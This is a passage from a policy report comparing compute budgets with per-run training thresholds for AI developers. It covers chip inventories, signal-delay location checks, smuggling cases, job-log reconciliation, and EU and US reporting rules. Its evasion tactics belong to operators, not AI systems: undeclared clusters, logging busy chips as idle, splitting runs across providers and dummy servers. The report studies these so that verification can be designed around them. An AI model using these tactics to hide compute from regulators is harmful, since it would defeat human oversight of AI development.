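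The hardware limits make the two monitoring tasks more alike. *A Narrow Path* would ban only enormous runs, but it would also require a license for any cluster of more than about 100 H100s, so its regulator would need a list of chips nearly as detailed as the one used to enforce a compute budget. A verifier could use a much shorter list only if the rules exempted small clusters entirely.

The draft treaty goes furthest, because it would gather chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuing access, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic, and could have chips switched off if doubts remained about their use. Keeping the inventory would then mean counting chips as they arrive and checking that none leave. Any larger cluster elsewhere would breach the treaty because of its location, so inspectors who found one would not have to establish what it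 had computed.

For known chips, consolidation would remove most of the difference between an inventory for a per-run threshold and one for a budget. It would not help much with undeclared chips. Sixteen H100s draw about 24 kilowatts at CoreWeave's rate, a fraction of what the unremarkable container draws, so the verifier would have to rely on sales records, informants and employees to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the verifier would need to search only once, when the agreement starts, provided it tracks every new chip from the factory onwards.

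Some clusters are small enough to stay outside the inventory. Sixteen H100s, for example, deliver 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year at 40% utilisation. They would need five years to reach the treaty's limit for training, but only six months to reach its separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Many research experiments need even less compute, and Scher describes clusters of about eight H100s as effectively undetectable.

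### Checking that listed chips are still there

Once a chip is on the list, the verifier can check on it in several ways. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes methods that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, could have working in about a year.

The simplest check is to visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the records. The agency's records are not ideal for this, because they show how many chips an exporter has shipped over time, not how many a site holds today. Only one class of approved data centres has to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

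Alternatively, the agency could pick chips at random by serial number and ask the owner to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country. If 5,000 of the example operator's 100,000 listed chips had gone elsewhere, 59 requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 5,000 (an original calculation). Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake chip.

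Sending in a few chips would hardly disturb a data centre, which replaces broken ones anyway. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that 0.45% a year needed replacing, which would be about 450 chips a year for the example operator. The verifier would also have to see the broken chips, because otherwise an operator could report working chips as broken and move them to a secret site.

The cheapest way to check the locations of large numbers of chips is to measure how long each one takes to answer a signal. A trusted server at a known place sends a message, and the chip identifies itself in its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds, round trip, can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away (an original calculation). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites estimates of less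 than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even the higher server estimate is only about 60 cents a year for each of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count (an original calculation).

Owners can interfere with these measurements by sending replies over longer routes to obscure where a chip is, or by using unusually fast private lines, which make a chip seem closer if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds. An attacker who takes over one of the servers can falsify its results. The method also cannot track chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip must be running and online to reply.

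The larger problem for a compute budget is precision. A delay check can suggest that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but it cannot distinguish two data centres in the same city or show who is renting the chip.

### Dummy servers

Demand for evasion is considerable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One case behind the estimate is an inventory discrepancy at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows that none of the missing chips may have reached China.

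A criminal case in New York concerns inspections that seemed to find nothing wrong. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, along with the company's general manager in Taiwan and an outside "fixer" (Fortune, 2026). They allegedly sent servers with banned Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors have not accused Super Micro itself of wrongdoing.

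According to Converge Digest, the indictment covers about $2.5 billion of purchases in 2024 and 2025, and alleges that servers worth $510 million went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. The defendants allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers in place of the real ones to satisfy the company's own compliance staff and US officials. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported that the Justice Department described surveillance video of workers using hair dryers to loosen the labels on real servers and then sticking the labels on the dummies. During one inspection, a defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

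Epoch AI estimates that the servers, which were recorded as being in Southeast Asia, held about 80,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to 141,000 H100s, though it assumes that as few as half may have been diverted. If all of the chips were diverted and one operator had gathered them in one place, that operator could have finished a 10^26 FLOP training run in three weeks.

In *Written Testimony* to a House committee in 2025, Allen cited a report that smugglers who learned of an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines. Because a label does not prove that the original machine is present, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends that inspectors check that the equipment works, examine stickers for tampering, and verify the identity of everyone who shows them around. A stronger test is to switch on a sample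 of the chips and verify each one's identity using its built-in key. This takes longer, but a dummy cannot pass it.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some of these checks compulsory for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him chip tracking was feasible. Nvidia has said publicly that it is developing software that estimates a chip's location from signal delays.

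The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. It is one of three chip-security bills that senators are considering for the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for that package on 3 December. The group presumably includes this bill.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, but it doesn't specify which one. Signal-delay checks and "periodic" inspections would both qualify. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Rehman has no legal training, but the Super Micro allegations support the objection.

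Even a strict version would produce only part of the inventory that either rule needs, because the bill applies only to chips abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the AI compute sold or made since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A developer that trains its models there could be entirely outside the scheme.

### Five missing clusters

Suppose the example operator declares its 100,000 H100s but also runs some undeclared clusters of 1,000 H100s each. (The calculations in this example are original.) Chips are sold in such quantities. CNAS (2025), a US think tank, found 132 offers of export-controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces, and the server sellers who stated their stock had around 1,200 chips on average, though CNAS calls these data patchy. Each undeclared cluster would draw about 1 MW, so it would be hard to identify from the outside.

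Five clusters would make the operator's true compute 5% higher than the declared total, if they were used as heavily as its other chips. An operator that declared using 90% of its compute budget would have used 94.5%, which is within the limit. One that declared 98% would have used about 103%.

At 40% utilisation, the five clusters together could not complete a 10^26 FLOP training run within a year. At the 10^15 FLOP/s per chip used so far, they would deliver 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so the run would take 19 months. To finish in a year they would need 63% utilisation, which is more than the roughly 50% that Baker and colleagues call common. Eight clusters at 40% utilisation would just reach 10^26 FLOP in a year.

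But 10^15 FLOP/s is the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers. The chip is almost twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. At 40% of the 8-bit speed, the five clusters would deliver 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so they could lose a fifth of this to slow connections between the sites and still complete the run. Sustaining 40% of the 8-bit speed may be optimistic, but 32% would be enough if the connections caused no slowdown.

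In this faster case, finding any one of the five clusters would leave the other four just short of 10^26 FLOP for the year. Under a budget, finding one only reduces the error from 5% to 4%. If the verifier has an independent 30% chance of finding each cluster, it has an 83% chance of finding at least one and about a one-in-400 chance of finding all five.

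## Job records: what working clusters show about small jobs

A verifier can use a complete list of chips to work out how much computing an operator could have done. Measuring actual use requires adding up the operator's jobs, and a large operator can run hundreds of thousands a month.

In logs from working clusters, a small share of jobs uses most of the chip time, so accounting for all of a developer's compute is probably easier than it sounds. But even among those jobs, many are far too small to reach a per-run threshold.

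### Reconciling one month

Reconciliation means checking that job logs, bills and chip inventories agree. The "compute provisioning audit" in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* is a version for cloud providers. The provider does all the work:

1. It collects the logs that record which chips each customer had and when, along with the bills and any readings of utilisation or power.
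2. It works out each job's FLOP from the number of chips, peak speed, utilisation and active seconds. If it has no utilisation reading, it infers one from power use or applies a default to the billed chip-hours.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the total against the chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor.

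Providers already hold most of the data. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, they record chip-hours for billing, and they record power and network traffic to keep their clusters working properly. Only some collect utilisation readings from individual chips.

The example operator's 100,000 H100s supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The workload in the table is invented. All calculations for this operator are original to this report, as are any others marked as original.

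| Entry | Jobs | Chip-hours (millions) | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run on 25,000 chips | 1 | 18.0 | 40% | 2.59 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning and large experiments | 20 | 12.0 | 20% | 0.86 × 10^25 |
| Inference for customers | 50 | 21.6 | 20% | 1.56 × 10^25 |
| Small jobs | 200,000 | 12.0 | 10% | 0.43 × 10^25 |
| Reserved but idle | – | 8.4 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 200,071 | 72.0 | – | 5.44 × 10^25 |

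Small jobs account for 99.96% of all jobs but only 17% of the chip-hours and 8% of the computing. If the operator lost the records of one small job in a hundred, 120,000 chip-hours would be missing, or 0.2% of the month's total. If it left out the 20 reinforcement learning runs and large experiments, 12 million chip-hours would be missing, and the check against the bills would expose the gap immediately. An operator hiding them more carefully would log those hours as idle. The total would then match the bills, and only power or utilisation readings could show that the chips had been working.

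Applying step 2's default of 40% utilisation to all 72 million billed hours gives 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice the true figure, because it counts idle chips and inefficient small jobs as if they were pre-training.

Peak speed can be uncertain too, because it depends on the number format. *OmniPilot* (2026), which describes a tool for planning inference on shared clusters, reports that the cluster's job database recorded utilisation and how each job ended, but not the model or the number format. A verifier with only that database could misjudge an H100's peak speed by nearly a factor of two.

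Checking logs against bills works best when the provider and the customer are separate companies, because both would have to falsify their records to hide a job. A developer that owns its chips has no such bills, so the verifier would have to compare the logs with the number of chips in the inventory multiplied by the hours in the month. This check would miss any chips left out of the inventory.

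Under a per-run threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a regulator that trusted the operator would need to follow only the run in the first row of the table, but would have to do so for almost four months.

### Published logs, 2023 to 2026

One of the first detailed logs of language-model development, published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, helps test whether the split between large and small jobs in that example is realistic. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers about 684,000 GPU jobs run from March to August 2023 on two clusters with a total of 4,704 A100s.

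In the Kalos cluster, pre-training accounted for 3.2% of jobs and 94.0% of chip time. Evaluation, which means testing models during and after training, accounted for 92.9% of jobs and 0.8% of chip time. In the other cluster, Seren, pre-training accounted for 0.9% of jobs and 69.5% of chip time. The laboratory served its users from a separate cluster, so these figures leave out inference for customers.

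Meta's research clusters were less dominated by large jobs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 months of records from two clusters with 24,000 A100s, covering 4 million jobs and more than 150 million chip-hours. Over 90% of the jobs needed less than one eight-chip server, but together took less than 10% of the chip time. Jobs on 256 or more chips took 66% of the chip time on the general cluster and 52% on the one used mainly for computer vision.

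At 40% utilisation, those 150 million chip-hours come to about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP (an original calculation), so all 4 million jobs together would have used less compute than a single run at the 10^26 threshold.

Both logs predate the growth of reinforcement learning, and both clusters are small by current standards. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports a somewhat newer log, which covers one project from December 2024 to March 2025. The project used a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s to adapt existing language models to medicine. Jobs on more than 128 chips made up 3.3% of jobs and 73.3% of chip time, while those on 32 chips or fewer made up 86.4% of jobs and 4.6% of chip time. Medium-sized jobs became more common as the project moved from pre-training to fine-tuning, so large jobs' share of chip time can change within months.

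Alibaba's 2026 log is far larger, with 155,410 chips in 17 clusters over 185 days, and it includes inference as well as training. Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, used the log to study electricity demand and extracted 77.8 million periods in which a job was running. Only 47.1% of these periods, with 58.8% of the chip-hours, matched an entry in the table of job start and end times. If the same 41.2% of chip-hours went unmatched at the example operator, 361 million chip-hours a year would be unexplained, enough for five training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

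The match improved abruptly around day 108, and from day 110 it covered 99.99996% of chip-hours. Li attributes the change to the data's coverage, not to how Alibaba ran its clusters, so the earlier gap may exist only in the published version of the data. The later match is encouraging because it shows that records can match almost perfectly even at this scale.

The number of records is not a serious obstacle. Li reduced a 351-gigabyte table to 858,816 rows that still held all the data needed for the power calculations. Automation will probably matter more as AI agents submit jobs themselves. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) reports that a Harvard cluster with about 2,000 AI chips handled 7.1 million jobs between 7 July and 1 August 2026, including jobs that used only ordinary processors. Agents were a minority of the users but submitted a substantial share of the jobs.

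### How small a job can the verifier ignore?

A verifier could ask for detailed records only of jobs above a certain size. It could calculate the total chip-hours of the smaller jobs by subtracting the logged hours from the billed ones, but it would not know what those jobs were or how efficiently they ran.

The table applies several cut-offs to the published logs. The last column shows how many runs of 10^26 FLOP would fit into the unlogged time if the example operator had the same mix of jobs and ran at 40% utilisation. The last two columns are original calculations.

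| Cluster | Jobs logged in detail | Share of jobs | Share of chip time | Chip time not logged | 10^26 runs that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos | 256 chips or more | Under 7% | Over 96% | Under 4% | Under 0.5 |
| Meta, general | 256 chips or more | Under 10% | 66% | 34% | 4.3 |
| Meta, vision | 256 chips or more | Under 10% | 52% | 48% | 6.1 |
| Meta, both | 8 chips or more | Under 10% | Over 90% | Under 10% | Under 1.3 |
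| SAKURAONE | More than 128 chips | 3.3% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 3.4 |
| SAKURAONE | More than 32 chips | 13.6% | 95.4% | 4.6% | 0.6 |
| SAKURAONE | More than 8 chips | 23.1% | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

At SAKURAONE, lowering the cut-off from 128 chips to 32 would quadruple the number of jobs logged but cut the unlogged time to about a sixth of what it was. That seems worthwhile when software does the logging. Lowering the cut-off further, to eight chips, would add far less logged time.

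When a verifier checks a compute budget, the error from unlogged small jobs depends on how heavily those jobs used the chips. Konishi and colleagues found that chips in jobs of 17 to 32 servers were typically busy 98% of the time, compared with about 20% in jobs of one or two servers. (This measures how often a chip was busy, not MFU.) If the verifier assumes 10% MFU for the example operator's unlogged jobs, when it could be as high as 40%, true use could exceed the estimate by 25% with the 128-chip cut-off, but by less than 4% with the 32-chip cut-off. An operator whose estimated use is 90% of its budget would stay within the budget even if true use were 11% higher, so an error of less than 4% is well within that margin.

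The verifier could also assume 40% utilisation for all unlogged hours. An operator that wanted a lower figure would then have to supply the records, so the verifier would not need to investigate every small job.

A verifier who enforces a per-run threshold and distrusts the operator would worry that the operator will split a forbidden run into records that each fall below the cut-off. With the 128-chip cut-off, the operator could fit in three such runs a year. With the 32-chip cut-off, the operator could not fit in even one at 16-bit speed, but could just fit in one at 8-bit speed. So the cut-off would have to be about as low as for a budget, and perhaps lower.

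None of these clusters belongs to a leading developer at its current scale. Even Meta's two clusters differ by 14 percentage points at the same cut-off, so a verifier would need to set the cut-off from each operator's totals and revise it as the mix of jobs changed.

### Large jobs are not all final runs

A job that counts as "large" in these logs can be far below a per-run threshold. A week-long job, the longest that Meta's scheduler allowed, would use about 2 × 10^22 FLOP on 256 A100s at 40% utilisation (an original calculation), which is one five-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP threshold. Logging large jobs may therefore capture most of a company's compute while a per-run threshold captures very little of it.

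Spending figures show a similar pattern. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Epoch AI reached the $500 million figure by estimating the cost of each run, assuming, for example, that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days.

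The OpenAI total is an unaudited figure based on press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024. Those documents included projections for the end of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess that OpenAI was spreading its reported research costs over two years.

Newer figures from two Chinese companies support the pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the documents that MiniMax and Z.ai published for their share offerings:

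| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is particularly uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Z.ai's spending figure excludes hardware the company owns, so the true share for final runs may be lower than 12.3%.

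These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If OpenAI's other research ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, those runs would still account for only about 18% of its research FLOP, instead of 9.6% (an original calculation).

This is consistent with pre-training taking 94% of chip time in Kalos. About 640 jobs there counted as pre-training, far more than the models the laboratory released, so the category must include restarts and probably runs that never led to a release.

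The current split is harder to determine. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but that total includes serving customers. Denain and Wu hoped that more share offerings would produce better data. Anthropic has since published its own offering documents, but it does not plan its compute by workload.

Researchers' own use of AI makes the split even less clear. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its researchers use AI heavily every day. That use is inference, so it would count towards a budget on all compute but not towards a per-run threshold.

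### Idle chips and failed jobs

Adding up the compute in a job log requires a rule for how to count certain entries, most commonly chips that a job has reserved but is not using. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) examined 40.1 million records from the Alibaba log and found that 52.7% described jobs that received chips but never became ready to run. This is a share of records rather than chip-hours, so it doesn't measure how much of the fleet's time was wasted.

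A budget in chip-hours would count such time in full, while a budget in FLOP would count almost none of it. A FLOP budget therefore gives an operator a reason to describe busy chips as idle. Power readings are a good check on that claim, because idle A100s in the Shanghai clusters drew about 60 watts, against a rated maximum of 400.

A full count also has to include failed and cancelled jobs, because counting only completed jobs would miss most of the computing in both the Shanghai and SAKURAONE clusters. In the Shanghai log, about 40% of jobs failed, and completed jobs used only 20% to 30% of the chip time. At SAKURAONE, jobs that users cancelled used 73.5% of the chip time. Most of that was probably useful work, since developers often set a training run to last longer than necessary and end it when the model stops improving.

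Interruptions cause more trouble under a per-run threshold than under full accounting, because the verifier has to join all the pieces of a run. On Meta's clusters, any run longer than a week had to appear as more than one job. Hardware failures also interrupt runs. Kokolis and colleagues project that a job on 16,384 chips would fail every 1.8 hours on average. At the same failure rate per chip, a 10^26 FLOP run on 25,000 chips for almost four months would stop more than 2,000 times (an original calculation). Jobs that restart automatically at Meta keep the same job number, but one training effort can still span several job numbers.

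Reinforcement learning makes the joining even harder. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model whose developers pre-trained it on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 for around four weeks. If all those chips were in use throughout, reinforcement learning took about 7.1 million chip-hours and pre-training 3.2 million (original calculations).

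During reinforcement learning, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips did inference for every chip that updated the model. A log that sorted chips by the kind of work they did would therefore list about four-fifths of the chips in the model's largest training job as inference. The developers also changed the layout of the training chips several times without starting a new run. A verifier enforcing a per-run threshold would have to recognise the inference chips and every layout of the training chips as parts of a single run.

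### Shared, mixed and rented chips

When several jobs share a chip, each should count only for its part, and the parts should never add up to more than one chip. This used to matter a great deal, as in a 2020 log from Alibaba where the average job asked for 0.7 of a chip. It matters less for large language models, which tend to fill a chip's memory and keep it busy.

Mixed fleets are a more persistent problem. *BootSeer* (2025) describes a single cluster with Nvidia H800s, A100s and much older V100s that received over 28,000 jobs in a week. At 16-bit speed, an hour on an H100 is worth about 3.2 hours on an A100 (an original calculation), so an operator cannot calculate a reliable total from a log that records only the number of chips. The log must also give the chip type, and if a job moves from one type to another, the operator has to log the two parts separately.

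Rented chips again create a risk of double counting. SpaceX, for example, now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so the same hours could appear in both its own report and a customer's. A simple fix is to list both the owner and the user in every record. The regulator could then count the hours against the user's budget and use the owner's report only as a check.

A customer can also divide its work among providers so that none of them sees the whole. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests a system for sharing information between providers, like those banks use to detect fraud. *Governing Through the Cloud* adds that providers should report how fast a customer is computing as well as its total compute.

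Suppose a developer splits a 10^26 FLOP run evenly between two clouds, using 12,500 H100s at each. After almost four months, each provider would have recorded 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the threshold. But from the first day, each could have reported that the customer was computing fast enough to reach 10^26 FLOP within eight months.

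## Reporting rules and official estimates: what monitoring costs

Governments already require some developers to report training compute, but for individual models rather than for everything a company runs. The rules and the studies behind them do give official figures for tolerable error and for hours of paperwork, and those figures allow a rough estimate of what full accounting would add. (Calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.)

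### The European Union's threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

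Providers estimate the compute themselves. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, describes two methods. One is the usual multiplication of chips, time, peak speed and utilisation. The other works from the size of the model and its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, each about the length of a short word. The factor of 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to pass one token forward through the model and about four more for the backward pass. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In another, training took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, or 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at an assumed 50% utilisation.

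Whichever method the provider chooses, the estimate must, in its best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission says it allows this margin because precise estimates are difficult, for example when the provider has to make one before training ends. The provider must also document its assumptions and uncertainties.

If a provider assumes 50% utilisation without measuring, its estimate could easily miss the 30% margin. In the H100 example, the estimate would miss it if true utilisation were below 35% or above 65%, and Epoch AI's range for pre-training is only 15% to 35%.

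A 30% margin of error matters little for a per-run threshold. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the threshold, but that model is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 10^25. The same margin on a company's total would matter much more. For the example operator, 30% of a year's compute is 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or almost four runs of 10^26. To be sure of staying within a compute budget, the operator would have to keep its own estimate below 77% of the limit.

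### How the EU could check the estimates

*Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends that providers report compute by both methods so that the regulator can compare the results. It also suggests that the rules allow a margin of error, but does not propose a figure. The Commission's Joint Research Centre published the study, which is external and does not represent the Commission's position.

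The two methods agree well when all the inputs are known. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. When some inputs must be guessed, hardware-based and parameter-based estimates can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. A provider could therefore be well outside the Commission's 30% margin without the comparison providing such evidence.

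They also propose using the harmonic mean of the two estimates, an average that is closer to the smaller one. The choice of average can decide a borderline case. If one method gives 7 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10^24, below the threshold, whereas the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, above it.

The comparison adds little burden because the AI Act already lets the regulator request the inputs. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the provider supplies all of these inputs and could falsify both estimates consistently. The regulator could make a third estimate from the energy used in training, or investigate models that perform unusually well for their declared compute.

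The study advises against requiring a log from every chip in a large cluster. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, hardware fails about every 30 minutes, which makes individual logs unwieldy. Regulators could instead accept the average number of chips in use, their average utilisation and the total running time. Those three figures are enough to calculate the compute of a declared run, and a company could total the compute of all its jobs the same way. However, they would not show a verifier who distrusts the company what its remaining chips were doing.

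Erben and colleagues treat finding undeclared runs as a separate and much less developed task. The options include making cloud providers identify their largest customers, mapping big clusters, and protecting employees who report violations. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so most of this would require help from other governments. They doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements. The EU therefore has a reporting rule for large runs but no reliable way yet to detect concealed ones.

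The burden of a per-run rule also depends on how many models cross the threshold. The study's forecasts of the number above 10^25 FLOP, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, had confidence intervals ranging from 25 to 2,007 models. Partly for this reason, the study recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. An entity-wide rule would not create a new case each time a company trained another model, so it could give the regulator fewer cases to handle if the threshold were low and each company trained many models.

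### The US proposal of 2024

The US Commerce Department came closer to asking for an inventory. Its proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have required quarterly notices from any US company that planned or carried out either of the following:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- the purchase or construction of a computing cluster able to perform more than 10^20 operations a second, with connections faster than 300 gigabits a second between its machines.

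Each notice would have covered plans for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, a company would have had to confirm in each of the following seven quarters that it had nothing new to report.

According to Erben and colleagues, developers usually have reliable estimates of training compute only in the last two weeks before training, once they have committed the chips. Three to twelve months ahead, they know roughly how large the model will be and the most compute they could use. Six months' notice of a large run is useful to a regulator, but its compute estimate would be too unreliable to deduct from a compute budget.

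The proposal would have covered only very large clusters. Its limit of 10^20 operations a second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, or about 50,000 at 8-bit speed. A company with ten separate clusters of 40,000 H100s each would own 400,000 chips but report no clusters, because none would reach the limit even at 8-bit speed. It would still have to report a training run above 10^26 operations on any of them. The proposal would therefore have worked tolerably well for reporting large runs if companies reported honestly, but not as the inventory for a compute budget.

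The department estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined. It thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. If all 15 had reported, the average would have been about 333 hours each, or a sixth of a full-time job. Those hours covered much more than counting operations, because the department also planned to ask about safety tests, cybersecurity and the ownership of model weights.

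*What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a briefing by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the executive order behind the proposal as repealed. But the reporting rule was still on the department's spring 2025 agenda, apparently at the final-rule stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including operations from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also applies to developers of the largest models. As signed, neither law required a company to report its total compute.

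The US requirement closest to a standing inventory is that validated data centres abroad keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The export agency would still need usage records to calculate total compute from those logs.

### What counts towards one model's total

Before a company can report a model's training compute, someone has to decide which work belongs to that model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, published guidelines on this in 2024. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) reports that the Forum would count only end-to-end training and leave out repeated operations and discarded branches (versions of a model that the developer trained and then abandoned).

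The case for these exclusions is that regulators use compute as a stand-in for a model's capability, and repeating an operation to save memory does not make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues reason similarly about abandoned versions, which they think contribute more to the progress of the field than to any single model.

Casper and colleagues answer that developers could move compute into any category the rules exclude. They would count everything a developer spends on a project. A developer may train and test several versions of a model and release only the best, but the rejected versions contributed to the released one. They make the same point about distillation, in which a developer uses a powerful "teacher" model to train a cheaper one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of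 the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which the company did not publish.

The Commission's guidelines fall between these positions:

| Work | Commission guidelines | Casper and colleagues | Budget on all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating operations to save memory | Out | In | In |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Out | In, with grey areas | In |
| Generating private synthetic data | In, with rejected samples | In | In |
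| Training a teacher model | Out | In | In, once |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Out | Out, if the only purpose is to reduce risk | In |
| Another developer's training of an open model | In, if the new model starts from its weights | Out | Out |

These choices can matter far more than the 30% margin. Suppose a model needs 8 × 10^24 operations, but its chips perform 1.2 × 10^25 because the developer repeats some to save memory. The model exceeds the EU threshold only if the repeats count. Including research has an even larger effect. Final runs use a small share of research and development compute, so a count that included all the research behind a model could be several times the count for its final run.

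The Forum's position on repeated operations seems better for a threshold meant to track capability, since counting repeats would penalise developers for saving memory. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument on teacher models, because distillation passes some of the teacher's ability to the student. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer trained a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a student with 5 × 10^24, the student's total would include the compute the teacher used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

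Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity will remain, for instance over basic research that later benefits many models. They would therefore require an itemised report that an auditor can check, in which the developer justifies each estimate and exemption, as companies do in financial accounts. They also want a separate cost threshold. A developer could stay under a single threshold by switching between synthetic data, which takes a lot of compute but is cheap, and data written by people, which costs money but takes no compute. It would be harder to stay under both thresholds this way.

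### What an entity-wide total settles

A budget on all compute avoids most of this dispute because all compute counts toward it. For example, nobody has to decide whether a teacher model that trained five student models should count once or five times.

Other boundary questions replace them. A developer can buy synthetic data from another company instead of generating it, which moves the compute to the seller's budget. If the seller is in a country without a limit, neither company's budget includes the compute. The regulator could charge it to the buyer, but Casper and colleagues point out that developers often do not know how much compute their queries to another company's closed model used. They suggest estimating it from the price, which would be less accurate than using a log. The regulator would also have to ensure that the seller did not report the same compute.

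The regulator must also define what counts as one company. Casper and colleagues would treat firms that formally collaborate on a model as one developer, so that they cannot divide the work to stay below a threshold. A budget needs a similar rule for subsidiaries and joint ventures. The rules would also have to cover mergers, since each company might already have its own allowance.

Open models create a different gap. A developer that downloads one benefits from a large training run without using any of its own budget. Casper and colleagues would exempt such resources because anyone can use them and their history is often hard to trace. They suggest still counting material that the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and continue training it with the count reset to zero. A budget would close this loophole,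 because the earlier training would already have used up part of it.

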